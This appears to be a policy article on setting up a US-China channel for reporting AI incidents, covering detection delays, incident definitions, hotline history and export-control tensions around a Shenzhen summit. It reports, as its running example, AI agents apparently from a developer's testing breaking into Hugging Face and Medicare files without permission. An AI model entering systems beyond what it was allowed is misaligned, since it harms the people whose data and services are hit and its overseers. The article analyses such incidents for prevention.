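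The victim of a breach by AI agents may notice it before the agents' developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A US-China channel should therefore let each government ask questions as well as send warnings. If Beijing asked whether an American company had been testing agents on a certain date, Washington would need to contact only a handful of developers to find out.

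Slow detection also makes a warning call less informative. In the earlier hypothetical example, Washington warned Beijing after 90% of accidents and, as a bluff, after 30% of deliberate attacks. If companies notice only a third of their accidents within the first month, Washington can warn Beijing about only 90% of that third, or 30% of all accidents. It would then call equally often after accidents and attacks, so neither a call nor silence would help Beijing tell which had happened.

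Some of the domestic reporting rules that the consultant Paul Triolo considers a precondition exist, but they probably would not have covered the Medicare case. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to a state office, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. China requires organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks within hours. This rule helps when the victim is Chinese and notices the breach, but it does not require a Chinese developer to report what its agent did abroad.

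Experts who spoke to VOA differed on what the US and China would count as an incident. Triolo expects the two governments to include cases where an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Medicare breach is an incident under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

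Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful because accidents and attacks call for different messages between the governments. The developer's government needs to explain an accident, whereas both governments may want to find the criminals behind an attack.

More than 30 private experts from the US and China did some of the groundwork in Dubai in November 2025, when they used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they came to better understand each other's terms for "loss of control". Officials could reuse the scenarios to find out whether each government would have called the other.

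A definition of a reportable incident broad enough to include the Medicare breach would also include many trivial events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI agents enter Chinese systems without permission 500 times a year and do real damage five times. If US officials called every time, Chinese officials would receive 99 harmless warnings for each important one and would soon stop paying attention. The two sides could instead exchange a monthly list of minor cases and telephone only if the agent was still active or had entered a system such as a hospital, a power grid or a government database, a test the Medicare breach would meet.

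Bessent and He have the authority to settle a dispute, but someone else has to examine the server logs. Triolo suggests using dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators as contacts. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more elaborate structure, with a coordinating group above subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Besides sending notifications, the groups would share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would resemble the private annual meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

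A first warning can omit how the model works and give only the time of the breach, the systems and records affected, and whether the agent has stopped. It is harder to decide whether to disclose how the agent got in. The victim needs this information to fix the flaw, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of other systems, and an intelligence agency could use the description to break into them. One solution is to tell the software's maker first and give the other government the details once a fix is available. Until then, the victim would have to disconnect the affected system or accept the risk.

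None of this would have kept the agent out of the Medicare files, but it could help prevent a government from mistaking an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, a risk that Tsinghua CISS warns of.

### When nobody answers

The United States and China already have a military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, which they agreed to set up in 2008. Its record is discouraging. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used the hotlines to China, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence ministers, which China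 refused. The two sides restored high-level military contacts only that November, at the same summit that led to the AI talks.

Analysts often give two reasons for China's silence on hotline calls, neither of which new equipment would change. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Chinese leaders may also fear that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast, and may use silence to show displeasure.

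The usual reply is that a channel costs very little. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to staff, and a misread incident would do $10 billion of damage. The channel then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an incident by one in 2,000. Both figures are invented, but the real running cost would surely be small. Even a channel that works half the time could lower the risk by that much.

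But a hotline that people expect to work can make a crisis worse if nobody answers, because two governments that have promised to warn each other will each read silence as a bad sign. The best protection is to use the hotline routinely. American and Soviet operators tested their leaders' hotline every hour, so they would have noticed quickly if nobody was at the other end. A monthly exchange of reports on minor AI incidents would serve the same purpose, because if one side stopped sending them, the other would notice before a crisis.

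Governments may also be more willing to answer an AI line than a military one. After the balloon was shot down, the Americans wanted to explain themselves and the Chinese wanted to show anger. A government whose hospitals are failing because of a foreign AI agent needs technical help from the caller, so refusing the call would hurt its own citizens. This favours a line between technical teams, separate from the one between armed forces, so that the teams can keep exchanging addresses and logs while their leaders refuse to speak. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

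### Competition in the week of the summit

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety.

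A dispute over export controls had taken over the Geneva talks, but in Shenzhen both leaders kept talking about AI despite a new restriction. This is only weak evidence against the view that competition makes cooperation impossible, because neither leader had to give anything up and Xi had other reasons to attend. He was hosting the regional summit, and the two countries had yet to settle their tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires in January 2027.

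Bessent argues that the two policies belong together. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In his speech on 10 November, he had warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence but conceded that the technology needed watching.

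Xi also accepts that the rivalry will continue. He told Trump that they should manage the disagreements they could not resolve immediately, to keep conflicts from escalating (The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026)). He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, made a similar argument about the chip rules but added that the United States should address the problems it had introduced. The Chinese side thus holds that Washington should correct the restrictions, which Bessent treats as settled policy.

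The restrictions may also be losing some of their value in negotiations. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. If that continues, Washington would get few safety concessions by offering H200s and would have to offer the better chips that it most wants to withhold.

Cooperation against crime has gone further. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. The Chinese list from September also records joint drug cases in which police arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Fraudsters already use AI, so investigators could extend this work to deepfakes and automated scams even if Bessent and He have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence.
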